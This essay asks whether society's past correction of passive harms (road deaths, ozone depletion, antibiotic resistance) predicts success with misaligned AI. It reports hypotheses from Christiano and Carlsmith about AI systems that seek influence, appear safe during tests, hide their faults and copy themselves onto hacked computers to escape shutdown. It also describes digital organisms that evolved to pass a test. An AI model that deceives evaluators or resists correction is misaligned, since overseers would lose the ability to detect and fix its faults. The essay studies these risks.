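# Adversarial and passive harms: how far past adaptation to technology is a guide to misaligned AI

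## The argument from past adaptation and the objection that AI may resist correction

The argument from past adaptation is a common reason for optimism about artificial intelligence (AI). Cars, cigarettes, steamboats and aircraft all killed people, and in each case governments, firms and ordinary users found ways to reduce the harm. According to this argument, they will do the same with AI. *Adaptation* means changes in society that reduce the harm from a technology already in use, such as speed limits, factory inspections, health warnings and new habits.

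The main objection is that an advanced AI system might react to attempts to correct it, whereas chimney smoke does not react to a clean-air act. Some researchers think such a system could hide from a correction, find a way round it, or act beforehand to prevent it. A *correction* is any deliberate step to stop or reduce a harm, such as a rule, a redesign, a recall, or retraining or shutting down an AI model.

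### The inference in premises

Written out, the optimistic inference has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Past technologies did serious harm.
2. Societies noticed the harm and corrected it, often late, but well enough to keep the technology.
3. Harm from AI will arrive gradually, so people will see small failures before large ones.

Therefore, societies will probably correct the harm from AI too.

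Premises 1 and 2 describe the past, and premise 3 describes the pace of the future. To connect the two, the argument also needs a *similarity premise*, which is easy to leave unstated. This premise is that harms from AI will resemble past harms in the features that made those harms correctable.

People correct a harm by detecting it, finding its cause, acting on the cause and measuring the result, and they repeat these steps if the result disappoints. This sequence is a *correction loop*. Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) describe a very similar cycle in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, in which a society assesses a risk, assesses the possible responses, implements some of them and measures how well they work. They call a society resilient when it has the capacity to keep this cycle going.

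Their opening examples come from the United Kingdom, where pedestrian collisions and the number of smokers both rose and later fell. Pedestrians became more careful, and speed limits and road-safety campaigns also reduced deaths. The loop could work here because officials could count collisions, lower a limit and count again, and because the force of a collision at a given speed did not change in response to the law.

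Bernardi and colleagues argue for deliberate effort and do not draw the optimistic conclusion themselves. They note that society took decades to act on smoking after people widely understood its effects, and they expect the cycle of adaptation to be harder for AI because the technology moves fast and the path from an AI system to a harm is often indirect. One threat they consider is a gradual loss of control to AI decision-makers. In response, they suggest limits on automation in high-stakes roles, human review, audits, and government agencies that could remove a harmful AI decision-maker. Audits and removal are easiest to imagine with a system that does not interfere with the auditors or officials.

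*AI as Normal Technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, comes much closer to making the whole inference. It compares AI to electricity and the internet, and argues that people can keep control of AI without drastic policies or technical breakthroughs. Its historical evidence comes from American industries in which competition drove safety down: steamboats in the nineteenth century, mining in the nineteenth and early twentieth, then meatpacking, garment factories and early aviation. In each industry, customers could not easily judge how safe a product was, and workers could not easily judge a workplace, so a firm could save money by skimping on safety while other people bore the consequences. Once regulation made firms bear those consequences, through inspections, liability or compulsory labelling, skimping no longer saved them money and competition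 stopped driving safety down.

They find the same pattern in self-driving cars. Waymo, which has a reputation for caution, leads the field, while Cruise lost its licence and fell behind, and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit. They offer social media as a counterexample, because researchers still dispute which harms the recommendation algorithms cause and regulators have moved slowly. A correction loop can thus stall at finding the cause even when nothing is resisting correction.

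Narayanan and Kapoor base premise 3 on the slow adoption of new technology. Electric dynamos took nearly forty years after Edison's first central generating station to show up in productivity statistics, because factory owners first had to redesign their buildings and reorganise their work. They argue that AI will spread at a similar pace, and most slowly where errors are serious, since an organisation will want to see reliable performance in minor tasks before it hands over major ones. They imagine a robot told to get paperclips from a store as quickly as possible. If it took the instruction literally and broke traffic laws or stole, its operators would shut it down at once and redesign it. Most of the disagreement is about whether misaligned AI will, like this robot, misbehave openly while the stakes are low, and whether shutting it down will work.

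### Misalignment and influence-seeking

A *misaligned* AI system pursues objectives that its developers or users did not intend. This can happen even when nobody wishes for harm and no part of the system breaks. The problem arises because developers of modern AI mostly do not write a system's objectives into it. Instead, they choose a measure of success, and a training process repeatedly adjusts the system towards behaviour that scores well on it. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, a report written at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, borrows an illustration. Developers train a system to reach the exit of a maze, and in every training maze a green arrow marks the exit. The system may learn to look for green arrows instead of exits. It would score perfectly in training either way, and the difference would appear only when someone put the arrow elsewhere.

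A system with this kind of fault won't necessarily resist correction. The developers can move the arrow, see the system go to the wrong place and retrain it on better mazes. Misalignment becomes harder to correct when the unintended objective gives the system a reason to keep its developers from noticing or changing that objective.

The best-known account of how training might produce such a system is *What failure looks like* (2019), by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano. He describes two slower routes to failure and rejects the picture of a single malicious machine that takes the world by surprise.

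Along one of them, machine learning makes people far better at pursuing goals they can measure than goals they cannot. For example, it is easier to reduce reported crime than actual crime, and a law-enforcement system that tries hard enough to lower reported crime can do so by suppressing complaints and hiding its own failures. People notice such distortions and patch the measures for a while, but in Christiano's account the patching eventually becomes too complex for human reasoning and must also rely on trial and error. This damages the detection and measurement parts of the correction loop, because the system has learned to improve the numbers that would reveal the harm.

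The other route runs through *influence-seeking* systems, which tend to gain and keep influence because influence helps them score well or reach their objectives. Influence covers much more than persuasion. A comment beneath the post stresses that it includes growth in power and numbers, up to and including military force. The argument goes in steps:

- Training searches through a huge number of possible ways for a system to behave, and keeps those that score well.
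- As the technology improves, some of these candidates will understand the world well enough to adapt their behaviour to a goal.
- A candidate that wants influence has a reason to score well, because developers give good scorers wider use.
- The score therefore cannot separate a system that wants what its developers want from one that merely finds good behaviour useful.

Christiano does not know how often training would produce systems that seek influence. One reason for concern is that very many goals would lead a system to seek influence, whereas the intended goal is a narrow target. He finds some reassurance in the fact that training modifies systems a little at a time, so a system might already be doing roughly the right thing before it was sophisticated enough for influence-seeking to earn it a good score. But he doubts that this reassurance lasts, since a more sophisticated system with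 a slightly wrong idea of its goal could improve its score either by correcting the idea or by seeking influence a little more. On balance, he finds it very plausible that influence-seeking would emerge by default.

He also explains why the usual remedy could backfire. If developers give more responsibility to systems that seem honest and helpful, seeming honest and helpful becomes the best way to gain influence, and a careless test for those qualities can make matters worse. He thinks any attempt to suppress influence-seeking depends on the suppressor knowing or understanding something that the system does not. If people lose that advantage, they will have to automate the suppression with a system that came out of the same kind of training.

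### Passive damage and adversarial agents

Carlsmith uses this possibility to contrast misaligned AI with ordinary technological accidents. The contrast depends on the hypothesis that an agent that plans and understands its situation well enough will by default have reasons to gain and keep power, because power is useful for almost any objective. Philosophers dispute this hypothesis and the theorems that some researchers have offered in support of it.

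He observes that the damage from a plane crash or a nuclear meltdown "remains passive". Contamination from a reactor is hard to clean up and contain, but it is not trying to spread, let alone with more intelligence than the people who want to contain it. A power-seeking system that its developers had lost control of would be trying to spread, and would be an adversary to anyone who wanted to correct it. A clean-up method that worked one day might fail the next because the system had adapted to it.

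In a footnote, Carlsmith admits that some harms fall between the passive and the adversarial. Pathogens, computer viruses and "grey goo" (hypothetical tiny machines that copy themselves without limit) are a closer analogy to misaligned AI than spilled radioactive material is, because their structure favours their own replication. A pathogen can even become resistant to a treatment without any plan, because the strains that survive it multiply. He still thinks these cases lack the relevant kind of agency and intelligence. Later in the report, he compares power-seeking systems to an engineered virus that escapes from a laboratory. His concern there is that such a virus gets harder to stop the longer it spreads, which leaves little room for learning from errors.

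The contrast matters for testing as well as clean-up. Carlsmith writes that aircraft, rockets and nuclear plants can be dangerous and complicated, but they never try to look safer than they are. A strategically aware AI system with a bad objective could have a reason to do so if passing the test would get it deployed. The closest parallel he finds is computer security, where defenders have long had to plan for what an opponent will do next.

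The Roots of Progress' *Developing a technology with safety in mind* offers the Wright brothers as a model for inventors of dangerous machines. The glider pioneer Otto Lilienthal had died in a crash, so the Wrights worked on control before they added an engine. They flew gliders like kites from the ground, and when they went up themselves they stayed low over soft sand. One reader objected that AI, unlike aeroplanes, might be adversarial. The reader suggested that the comparison would be fair only if the Wrights had had to fear that aeroplanes might "decide" to fly safely until someone had invented the jet engine, and then "decide" to crash all at once.

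The absurdity shows how much aviation safety depended on aeroplanes having no goals of their own. The Wrights could trust their wind tunnel because a wing has no motive to distort a measurement. Later engineers could learn from crashes because they happened one at a time, while aircraft were still small and few. In the reader's version, a long record of safe flights would give no information about the danger, and there would be no early crash to investigate.

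Another participant in the discussion replied that this assumption was itself in doubt. The participant said that nothing like unbounded power-seeking had yet appeared and that the assumption had predicted little, but that anyone who accepted the adversarial picture would have reason to worry much more. Evidence on weaker forms of resistance has since complicated that reply. Narayanan and Kapoor, who regard catastrophic misalignment as speculative, accept that leading models have already shown some deceptive behaviour, though they class it as an engineering problem.

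### Where the objection lands

Someone making this objection can agree that road deaths fell and steamboats became safer, and so accept premises 1 and 2, but they dispute the similarity premise. If past harms were correctable partly because they did not react to correction, then past success is evidence only about AI harms that do not react either. Carlsmith accepts something close to the optimistic view of those harms. If an AI system does not seek power, he finds it hard to see why people would fail to notice, contain and correct the problem before it threatened humanity's future.

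The objection also weakens premise 3 indirectly. Gradual progress helps only if early failures are visible, and a system that could foresee correction might avoid showing them. Capabilities could then rise gradually without a matching rise in the evidence of danger. Carlsmith quotes the researcher Ben Garfinkel, who expects instead that with gradual progress people should notice a real problem well before it becomes catastrophic. How far early failures would serve as warnings is a separate dispute.

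Carlsmith thinks that even if AI resists correction, serious incidents could lead to recalls, new laws and international agreements, and that these might well be enough for correction to succeed. In 2021 he put the chance of an existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070 at about 5 per cent, and a year later at more than 10 per cent. Each estimate combines his answers to several questions that are easy to confuse.

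Whether AI systems will resist correction at all depends on what behaviour training produces. Christiano's argument gives a reason to expect AI systems to seek influence, while Narayanan and Kapoor's argument about adoption gives a reason to expect organisations to reject badly behaved systems early. Observations of deployed systems can support either side.

The danger from an AI system that resists human control depends on how capably it resists. In Carlsmith's easy case, a laboratory notices a system opening a Bitcoin wallet and can shut it down. The serious problem is his hard case, in which the system has hacked into an unknown number of computers and left copies of itself on them. He adds that the system's success depends on the strength of its opponents as well as its own ability, and that those opponents may have capable AI of their own. Narayanan and Kapoor go further and deny that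 AI is in any useful sense more intelligent than people who work with AI.

**What can people learn from past harms that did resist correction?** The similarity premise could fail for road accidents but hold for other past harms. Germs, fraudsters and companies under threat of regulation have all responded to attempts to stop them, in very different ways. Even in Narayanan and Kapoor's industrial cases, where the technology itself could not resist, a boiler's owner could argue with a safety inspector. People can check the historical record to see whether societies overcame that kind of resistance, only contained it or lost years to it, and the answer may differ from case to case.

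## How societies corrected harms that do not react

Road deaths and the thinning of the ozone layer are nearly pure cases of *passive harm*, which is harm whose source does not change in response to correction. They are also among the best evidence for the argument from past adaptation. Officials and scientists have measured both for decades, so we can trace each step of the correction loop and see how long it took.

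### Road deaths in the United States

The usual measure of danger on American roads is deaths per 100 million vehicle miles. Dividing by distance separates the risk of driving from the amount of driving. Figures before 1975 come from older death records, and later ones come from a national census of fatal crashes.

| Year | Deaths | Deaths per 100 million vehicle miles |
|---|---|---|
| 1921 | about 13,000 | about 24 |
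| 1966 | about 51,000 | about 5.5 |
| 1975 | about 44,500 | about 3.4 |
| 2014 | about 32,700 | 1.08 |
| 2021 | about 43,200 | about 1.4 |
| 2025 | 36,640 (estimate) | 1.10 (estimate) |

The last row comes from *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate in 2025*, by the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety agency. Nearly three times as many people died in traffic crashes in 2025 as in 1921, but Americans drove about sixty times as far, so the risk of death per mile was about 95 per cent lower.

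Police and coroners recorded road deaths, so detecting the harm required no theory. Finding the causes took longer. For decades, safety campaigners mostly blamed bad driving, and cities and states responded with licences, traffic signals, road markings and policing. From the 1940s, researchers such as the engineer Hugh DeHaven asked instead why some people survived a crash that killed others. Much of the explanation was that people struck the steering column or the dashboard, both of which manufacturers could redesign.

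Congress acted on this in 1966 by giving the federal government power to set safety standards for new vehicles. New cars had to have seat belts from 1968, but no state made adults wear them until New York did in 1984. Front airbags became compulsory in the late 1990s, and electronic stability control, which brakes individual wheels to stop a skid, about a decade later. Bernardi and colleagues sort responses to AI into those that avoid a harmful use, those that defend against the initial harm and those that remedy its effects. The same groups fit road safety, where a speed limit belongs to the first, a seat belt to the second and an ambulance service to the third.

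The death rate fell by a little over 3 per cent a year both from 1921 to 1966 and from 1966 to 2014, so the effect of the 1966 laws is hard to see in the figures. Without federal standards, earlier improvements such as better roads and more experienced drivers might have stopped lowering the rate. The long decline is good evidence that Americans corrected the harm, but weak evidence about which correction caused it.

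The decline then stopped. Deaths rose sharply from 2020, during the COVID-19 pandemic, and Smart Cities Dive (2026) cites an AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety report that links the rise to speeding, distraction and aggressive driving. By the end of 2025, deaths had fallen for fifteen quarters in a row, and NHTSA describes the 2025 fatality rate as the second lowest since 1975. The headline of the U.S. Department of Transportation's *Trump's Transportation Department Announces Record-Low Traffic Deaths & Fatality Rates in 2025* (2026) is overstated, since deaths had only returned to their 2019 level and the rate was still slightly above that of 2014.

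### The ozone layer

Scientists proposed a cause of ozone depletion before anyone had detected the harm. Manufacturers had used chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) in refrigerators and aerosol sprays since the 1930s, partly because these chemicals hardly react with anything. In 1974, the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland argued that this stability was dangerous because it would let CFCs survive long enough to drift into the stratosphere, where strong ultraviolet light would break them apart and release chlorine. One chlorine atom can destroy many ozone molecules because the reactions don't use it up. Ozone absorbs ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer and damages crops.

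The United States banned CFCs in most aerosols in 1978, based on the hypothesis and laboratory chemistry, but other uses kept growing. In 1985, British Antarctic Survey scientists reported that ground measurements at Halley Research Station showed ozone over Antarctica thinning sharply each spring.

Scientists measure ozone in Dobson units, 100 of which correspond to a layer of pure ozone one millimetre thick at ordinary temperature and pressure. They define an ozone hole as an area with fewer than 220 units, because nobody had observed a lower value before 1979. According to NASA's *Ozone Hole Reaches Its 2026 Maximum*, the lowest value over Antarctica was 194 units in 1979, 154 in 1983, 124 in 1985 and 73 in 1994.

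Governments adopted the Montreal Protocol on 16 September 1987, a little over two years after the report from Halley. The original treaty would only have halved the use of the main CFCs by about the end of the century. Amendments in 1990 and 1992 turned the cut into a phase-out, which took effect in rich countries by 1996 and in developing countries by 2010. Every country eventually joined.

Scientists track both the ozone-depleting chemicals and the hole to measure the result. The chemicals peaked in the Antarctic stratosphere around 2000. They have since fallen by about a third relative to their level before the hole appeared, as Stephen Montzka of the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) explains in IT-Online's *2025 ozone hole ranks as 5th-smallest since 1992* (2025). The size of the hole varies much more from year to year. In 2025 it covered about 18.7 million square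 kilometres on average during the peak season. A year later it covered 25 million, the seventh largest in 48 years of monitoring.

NOAA (2026) attributes the change between those two years to the weather, because an unusually strong ring of winds around the pole trapped cold air in which chlorine destroys ozone efficiently. Paul Newman, who leads ozone research at NASA, calculates that the 2026 hole would have been one to two million square miles larger with the chlorine levels of 2000. Scientists can correct for the weather because they know the chemistry and measure the chlorine separately. Without that correction, someone comparing only those two years might conclude that the treaty had stopped working.

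Full recovery is still decades away. Based on the 2022 scientific assessment, the World Meteorological Organization (WMO) expects ozone to return to its 1980 level by about 2040 over most of the world, 2045 over the Arctic and 2066 over the Antarctic. Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026) describes more recent research in which industrial emissions and space debris delay recovery by up to a decade, into the 2070s. The core report of the next assessment is due at the end of 2026. Correction took thirteen years from hypothesis to treaty and another thirteen to the peak in ozone-depleting chemicals. On the 2022 projections, the Antarctic will need about 66 years from that peak to recover.

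### Why the corrections held

A measurement of a passive harm stays valid after a rule comes in. Scientists have measured ozone with Dobson instruments at the South Pole since 1962, according to CIRES's *NOAA, NASA rank 2026 ozone hole among 10 largest on record* (2026), and a reading from the 1960s is comparable with one from 2026. A treaty now depends on these readings, but that does not change the amount of ozone above the instrument. Crash deaths are a similarly stable measure, but vehicle emissions are not, because manufacturers have built cars that behave differently during a test.

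Corrections to a passive harm also accumulate. Seat belts remained useful after airbags arrived, because crash forces do not adapt to seat belts. Governments built on the Montreal Protocol in the same way. Many manufacturers replaced CFCs with hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which do not deplete the ozone layer but are powerful greenhouse gases. In 2016, governments agreed to phase down HFCs through the Kigali Amendment, without having to solve the CFC problem again. The International Ozone Commission's *World Ozone Day 2026* (2026) cites an estimate that the amendment will avoid 0.3 to 0.5°C of warming by 2100.

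Finally, a passive harm does not adapt when a correction fails. For the 1974 model year, federal rules led manufacturers to fit new cars with a device that kept the engine from starting until the people in front had fastened their seat belts. Drivers hated it, and Congress outlawed the requirement within months. This was a political setback, but the belts were just as effective when states began requiring people to wear them ten years later.

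The Montreal Protocol does not restrict ozone-depleting substances that factories use as feedstock, the raw material for other chemicals. Negotiators allowed this because they assumed that only 0.5 per cent of the feedstock would escape into the air, according to *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer* (Reimann, Western and colleagues, 2026). The 2022 assessment found larger emissions than expected. The mistaken assumption has delayed the ozone layer's recovery, but the chemicals did not seek out the exemption, and governments can still end it.

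Delay can still cause harm. Chlorine and bromine from these substances can stay in the atmosphere for decades to centuries, and old building insulation and landfills still leak the substances. A passive harm can therefore grow while people hesitate, and some of the damage can be permanent, but the harm does not adapt to earlier attempts to correct it.

### How long correction took

*Late lessons from early warnings*, a two-volume report by the European Environment Agency (2001 and 2013), examined the delay between warning and action. The first volume has fourteen case studies, including CFCs, asbestos and "mad cow" disease. The starkest case is asbestos. Lucy Deane, a British factory inspector, described the harm from its dust in 1898, and Britain completed its ban in 1999. edie's *Precautionary principle important for decision-makers, new research shows* puts the deaths from mesothelioma,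 a cancer that asbestos causes, in the hundreds of thousands. Asbestos does not react to regulation, so the case shows that a passive harm can still go uncorrected for a century. In other cases, such as leaded petrol, tobacco and fossil fuels, companies worked to prolong the delay.

Few of the early warnings that people have called false alarms clearly were, which weakens one possible reason for waiting. For the first volume, the agency looked for false alarms, meaning precautions that later proved unnecessary, and found none it considered strong enough to include, a gap that critics noticed. For the second volume, Steffen Foss Hansen and Joel Tickner reviewed 88 cases that somebody had called a false alarm and found that only four clearly were. These were the American responses to swine flu in 1976 and to a maize blight, and the restrictions on saccharin and irradiated food. They concluded,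 in a passage quoted by The Nature Institute, that "fear of false positives is misplaced".

The count does not support so strong a conclusion. A commentary published by Cambridge Network objects that a case qualified as a false alarm only if regulators had already acted and the scientific evidence of low risk deserved high confidence, which the chapter sets at 67 to 95 per cent. This definition excludes scares that never led to regulation and those that scientists still dispute. The 88 cases were also all alleged false alarms, so they cannot show how often early warnings in general are right. They do show that complaints of overreaction are often mistaken or premature, which weakens one common excuse for the delays described in the other chapters.

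### Drivers who offset safety rules

Road deaths involve drivers as well as cars, and drivers do react. This is the central point of the economist Sam Peltzman's *The Effects of Automobile Safety Regulation* (1975). He argued that if a seat belt or a padded dashboard makes a crash less harmful to the driver, the driver has less reason to avoid crashing, and may give up some of the extra safety by driving faster or less carefully.

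Engineering studies at the time implied that deaths would have been about 20 per cent higher without the compulsory safety devices. Peltzman tested this by estimating how the death rate had depended on factors such as income, speed, alcohol and the share of young drivers before regulation, then projecting that relationship forward to 1972. The actual death rate was about as high as the projection, so he concluded that drivers had offset the benefit almost completely. His figures over time also suggested that fewer people inside cars had died but that pedestrian deaths and non-fatal accidents had increased, as one would expect if protected drivers were taking more risks with other people's safety.

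Peltzman's projection is the weak point in his argument. The death rate had been falling for decades before 1966, and he had to assume that the causes of that fall would have continued to work in the same way. Crandall and Graham (1984), in *Automobile Safety Regulation and Offsetting Behavior*, found signs of riskier driving but a clear net saving of lives among people in cars. Cohen and Einav (2003), in *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior and Traffic Fatalities*, compared American states as they introduced seat-belt laws at different times. They found that belt use reduced deaths overall, though by less than NHTSA had estimated, with no significant evidence that belted drivers became more careless.

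Airbags and antilock brakes did worse than seat belts. In *An Exploration of the Offset Hypothesis Using Disaggregate Data*, Winston, Maheshri and Mannering (2006) found no significant effect of these devices on collisions or injuries, and attributed this to drivers trading the added safety for quicker trips. The difference may arise because drivers can feel antilock brakes working on a wet road but notice a seat belt's protection only in a crash. Offsetting seems to be real for some devices and small for others, and the evidence does not support Peltzman's claim that it cancels the entire benefit of seat belts.

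This reaction differs in kind from the one that worries Carlsmith. Drivers who speed up because they feel safer are not trying to defeat the seat-belt law, and their fear of injury limits how much of the safety benefit they lose by driving faster. They also do not hide the result, so Peltzman could look for it in ordinary pedestrian statistics. Roads are therefore not perfectly passive, but drivers' reactions made particular corrections less effective without stopping the loop of correction.

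### Unreported CFC-11

The people involved in the ozone case were sometimes deliberately evasive. Manufacturers once used CFC-11, a chlorofluorocarbon, to make insulating foam. The Montreal Protocol required countries to end production of it worldwide by 2010, and they had reported almost none since 2006.

Montzka and colleagues (2018), in *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11*, found that the gas's concentration at remote measuring stations fell at a constant rate from 2002 to 2012, and then the decline slowed by about half. Old foam was also leaking CFC-11, and changes in atmospheric circulation could have affected the readings, so they had to rule out both explanations. The difference in concentration between the northern and southern hemispheres had grown by half, which pointed to a new source in the north. Air rich in CFC-11 had also begun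 to reach the Mauna Loa observatory in Hawaii together with other industrial pollutants. They estimated that annual emissions had risen by about 13,000 tonnes, or a quarter, and suspected unreported production.

Rigby and colleagues (2019), in *Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations*, used frequent measurements from stations in South Korea and Japan. They traced the air back along the winds that had carried it and found that about 7,000 tonnes a year of the increase came from eastern China, mainly the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. This was at least 40 to 60 per cent of the global rise. Investigators from the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, had also found Chinese foam manufacturers who admitted to using CFC-11. Chinese authorities stepped up inspections, and by 2019 global emissions had fallen back to about their 2008 to 2012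 average.

The producers could leave CFC-11 out of their records, but they were exposed by measurements of the gas in places they did not control, such as the air over Mauna Loa. The gas itself could not act to hide the evidence. For the comparison with AI, it matters whether evidence about a misaligned system would be equally independent of that system. If developers learn about the system mainly from its answers and its behaviour in tests, their position is closer to relying on the producers' records than on measurements of the air.

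Even with this advantage, the loop took about six years to detect the new emissions. Rigby and colleagues could not locate the remaining share because too few stations were near other possible sources. WMO's *Expanding the Watch* describes the episode as a wake-up call for monitoring, but the response has been uneven. In September 2026, WMO warned that the ability to track the ozone layer's long-term recovery is disappearing (Arete News, *Ozone recovery advances as the global monitoring network shrinks*, 2026).

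## Passive, selection-driven and strategic harms

In the CFC-11 case, some foam manufacturers responded to the Montreal Protocol by secretly continuing to use the gas, which did not itself react to the treaty. Saying that a harm "resists correction" therefore tells us little until we know what resists and how. *Adversariality* is the degree to which a harm responds to correction in ways that defeat the correction. A *passive harm* has no adversariality. A *selection-driven harm* comes to resist correction without any plan, because the variants that escape correction survive and multiply, as resistant bacteria do under antibiotics. A *strategic harm* is produced or protected by an agent that anticipates corrections and acts to defeat them, as a smuggler does.

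### Four tests

| Question | Passive | Selection-driven | Strategic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the harm change after a correction in ways that defeat it? | No | Yes | Yes |
| Does it need failures to learn from? | It does not learn | Yes | No |
| Can it act before the correction arrives? | No | No | Yes |
| Can it act on the corrector? | No | Only by accident | Yes |

The words "in ways that defeat it" narrow the first question. Drivers who speed up because they have seat belts are changing their behaviour, but the belts still save lives, so road deaths remain close to the passive end.

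The next two questions separate selection from strategy. A few bacteria may happen to resist a drug before anyone has invented it, but they become common only after the drug has killed the others. A smuggler who reads about a new scanner can change route before customs officers switch it on. The smuggler can also act on the corrector, in this case by bribing the officers. Disabling an alarm or lobbying against a law would count too.

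### The source of a harm and its owner

A passive source of harm can have a strategic owner. Asbestos is passive, for example, but asbestos companies lobbied to protect their interests. To tell the two apart, we can imagine that the owner has disappeared. Asbestos in an abandoned factory is still dangerous, but nobody will hide the survey results or challenge the removal order in court. Drug-resistant bacteria would be just as hard to treat if every company that had profited from antibiotics closed.

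The distinction affects which remedies are available. Governments can't influence bacteria with taxes, lawsuits, buyouts or liability, but they can influence owners this way. In Narayanan and Kapoor's example, steamboat companies stopped skimping on safety once it no longer saved them money.

AI could involve either problem or both. A developer might fight a rule on behalf of a system that does nothing to protect itself. Persuading or compelling the developer is then enough. If the system hides its faults from the developer, even a fully cooperative developer may fail to correct it.

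### Passive harm and selection in numbers

If a correction removes 20 per cent of what remains of a passive harm each year, about 11 per cent (0.8^10) is left after ten years. The work is proportionally as effective in the tenth year as in the first, and doing more of it is always better.

Selection breaks this pattern. Let *p* be the share of a population that resists a treatment, *r* the survival rate of the resistant variants and *s* the survival rate of the susceptible ones. After one round of treatment, the resistant share is:

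p′ = p·r / (p·r + (1 − p)·s)

Suppose one variant in a million is resistant, and in each round all resistant variants survive (r = 1) but only 1 per cent of susceptible ones do (s = 0.01). Each round multiplies the ratio of resistant to susceptible variants by r/s, or 100. The ratio rises from 1:1,000,000 to 1:10,000, then 1:100, then 1:1. Half the survivors are resistant after three rounds, and 99 per cent after four.

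The total population is misleading while this happens. A population of a billion would shrink to about 10 million, then 101,000, then 2,000, and after a fourth round to only 1,010. Anyone tracking only the total would see three excellent results before the treatment more or less stopped working. This simple model also leaves out that the survivors could then multiply.

It also takes much longer to lose resistance than to gain it. Resistant variants are often at some disadvantage when the treatment is absent. If they then survived only 95 per cent as well as susceptible ones, it would take about 270 generations for the ratio of resistant to susceptible variants to fall from one to one back to one in a million.

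Encouragingly, the formula also implies that if *p* is zero it stays at zero, because selection can only favour variants that exist. This is one reason doctors treat tuberculosis with several drugs at once. If one bacterium in a million resists each of two drugs, and the two kinds of resistance are independent, only one in a trillion resists both.

### Resistance in bacteria and crop pests

Antibiotic resistance is the largest measured harm of this kind. In *Global burden of bacterial antimicrobial resistance 1990–2021*, Naghavi, Vollset and colleagues (2024) estimated that 1.14 million people died in 2021 who would have lived if their infections had responded to drugs. Their larger figure of 4.71 million includes those deaths and counts everyone who would have lived without a resistant infection. Deaths due to resistance in MRSA, a common hospital bacterium, rose from about 57,000 in 1990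 to 130,000 in 2021.

One forecast is that antibiotic resistance will cause 1.91 million deaths in 2050. La Nouvelle Tribune's *Antibiotiques* (2026) puts the total for 2025 to 2050 at about 39 million deaths. It also reports that since 2018 resistance has risen by 5 to 15 per cent a year in more than 40 per cent of the combinations of bacterium and drug that the World Health Organization (WHO) monitors.

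These are modelled estimates, and for many countries they are based on little data. The Straits Times' *Drug-resistant infections putting modern medicine at risk, WHO warns* reports that only 36 per cent of countries have a national laboratory that can test for resistance in everything the WHO monitors. Nearly nine countries in ten have a plan to deal with resistance, but only 42 say they have funded, carried out and monitored theirs.

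Deaths from resistance fell by more than half among children under five between 1990 and 2021, but rose by more than 80 per cent among people aged 70 and over. Naghavi and colleagues take the fall among children as evidence of how much infection prevention matters. Unlike a new antibiotic, vaccines and clean water stop infections without exposing bacteria to a drug, so they do little to favour drug-resistant bacteria.

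Recent American figures show some of these harms growing and others shrinking. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) now puts the toll of drug-resistant infections at 50,800 deaths a year, though this total is not comparable with earlier ones, according to Discover Magazine's *New CDC Report Puts Drug-Resistant Infections at 9.7 Million and 50,800 Deaths*. Infections with *Candida auris*, a drug-resistant fungus, rose tenfold between 2019 and 2023. Infections with *C. difficile*, a gut bacterium, fell by 9 per cent between 2018 and 2023, which the CDC attributes to better prevention and more careful prescribing, according to dpa-AFX's *CDC Warns Of Rising Drug-Resistant Infections And Deaths In US*. *C. difficile* is an imperfect example because it is not usually resistant itself, but thrives when antibiotics kill its competitors. Still, by using fewer antibiotics, hospitals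 reduced a harm that antibiotic use had made worse.

In 1996 American growers began planting cotton and maize that carried genes from the bacterium *Bacillus thuringiensis* (Bt). These genes make the plants produce proteins that kill certain insects. Regulators expected insects to evolve resistance, so they required growers to plant *refuges*, areas of ordinary crops where susceptible insects could survive.

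In the model, a refuge works by raising *s*. If a fifth of the crop is refuge, and 1 per cent of susceptible insects survive on the rest, about 21 per cent of them survive overall. The ratio of resistant to susceptible insects then grows about fivefold each generation instead of a hundredfold, and resistance takes nine generations rather than three to reach half the population.

Inheritance can delay resistance much further. In many pests, an insect needs two copies of a resistance gene to survive on a Bt plant. If one copy in a thousand is the resistant version, about one insect in a million has two. When that survivor mates with one of the many susceptible insects from the refuge, their offspring have only one resistant copy and die on the Bt crop.

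Arizona growers planted refuges, and the pink bollworm, a cotton pest, stayed susceptible to Bt cotton for more than a decade. They later added mass releases of sterile moths, and in 2018 the US Department of Agriculture declared the insect eradicated from the country's cotton. Most Indian growers did not plant refuges. Resistance to the first Bt cotton appeared in India within about eight years, and resistance to a version with two Bt proteins followed in the next decade. Refuges may not explain the whole gap, because climate and farming practice also differ between the two countries. Refuges have also failed where the plants produced too little toxin to kill insects with only one copy of a resistance gene, as with the western corn rootworm in the American Midwest.

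A refuge is an unusual correction because the farmer deliberately leaves some pests alive to slow the spread of resistance. This would make no sense against a passive harm such as a dangerous steering column, because removing some dangerous columns doesn't make the remaining ones more dangerous.

### Organisms that "played dead"

Selection can also defeat a test, which is closer to the worry about AI. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects first-hand accounts from researchers who evolve computer programs. One is from Charles Ofria, who was studying how digital organisms cope with a high mutation rate. These organisms are small programs that copy themselves, sometimes with errors, and compete for computing time.

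Ofria wanted to stop the organisms from evolving to copy themselves faster. Whenever a mutation occurred, his system paused, measured the mutant's copying rate in a separate test environment and deleted the mutant if it was faster than its parent. Copying rates stayed level at first but then started rising again. Ofria eventually found that the test environment always supplied the same inputs. The organisms had evolved to stop copying themselves when those inputs appeared, so they passed the test and copied themselves quickly outside it.

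Ofria then gave the test environment the same random mix of inputs as the ordinary one. This helped, but copying rates still rose. Chance now determined whether some organisms performed the tasks that sped up their copying, and a mutant that performed them half the time had a 50 per cent chance of passing the test. Ofria finally succeeded by tracking copying rates along each line of descent as the organisms ran in the ordinary environment, rather than in a separate test, and deleting any organism that would have outpaced its ancestors.

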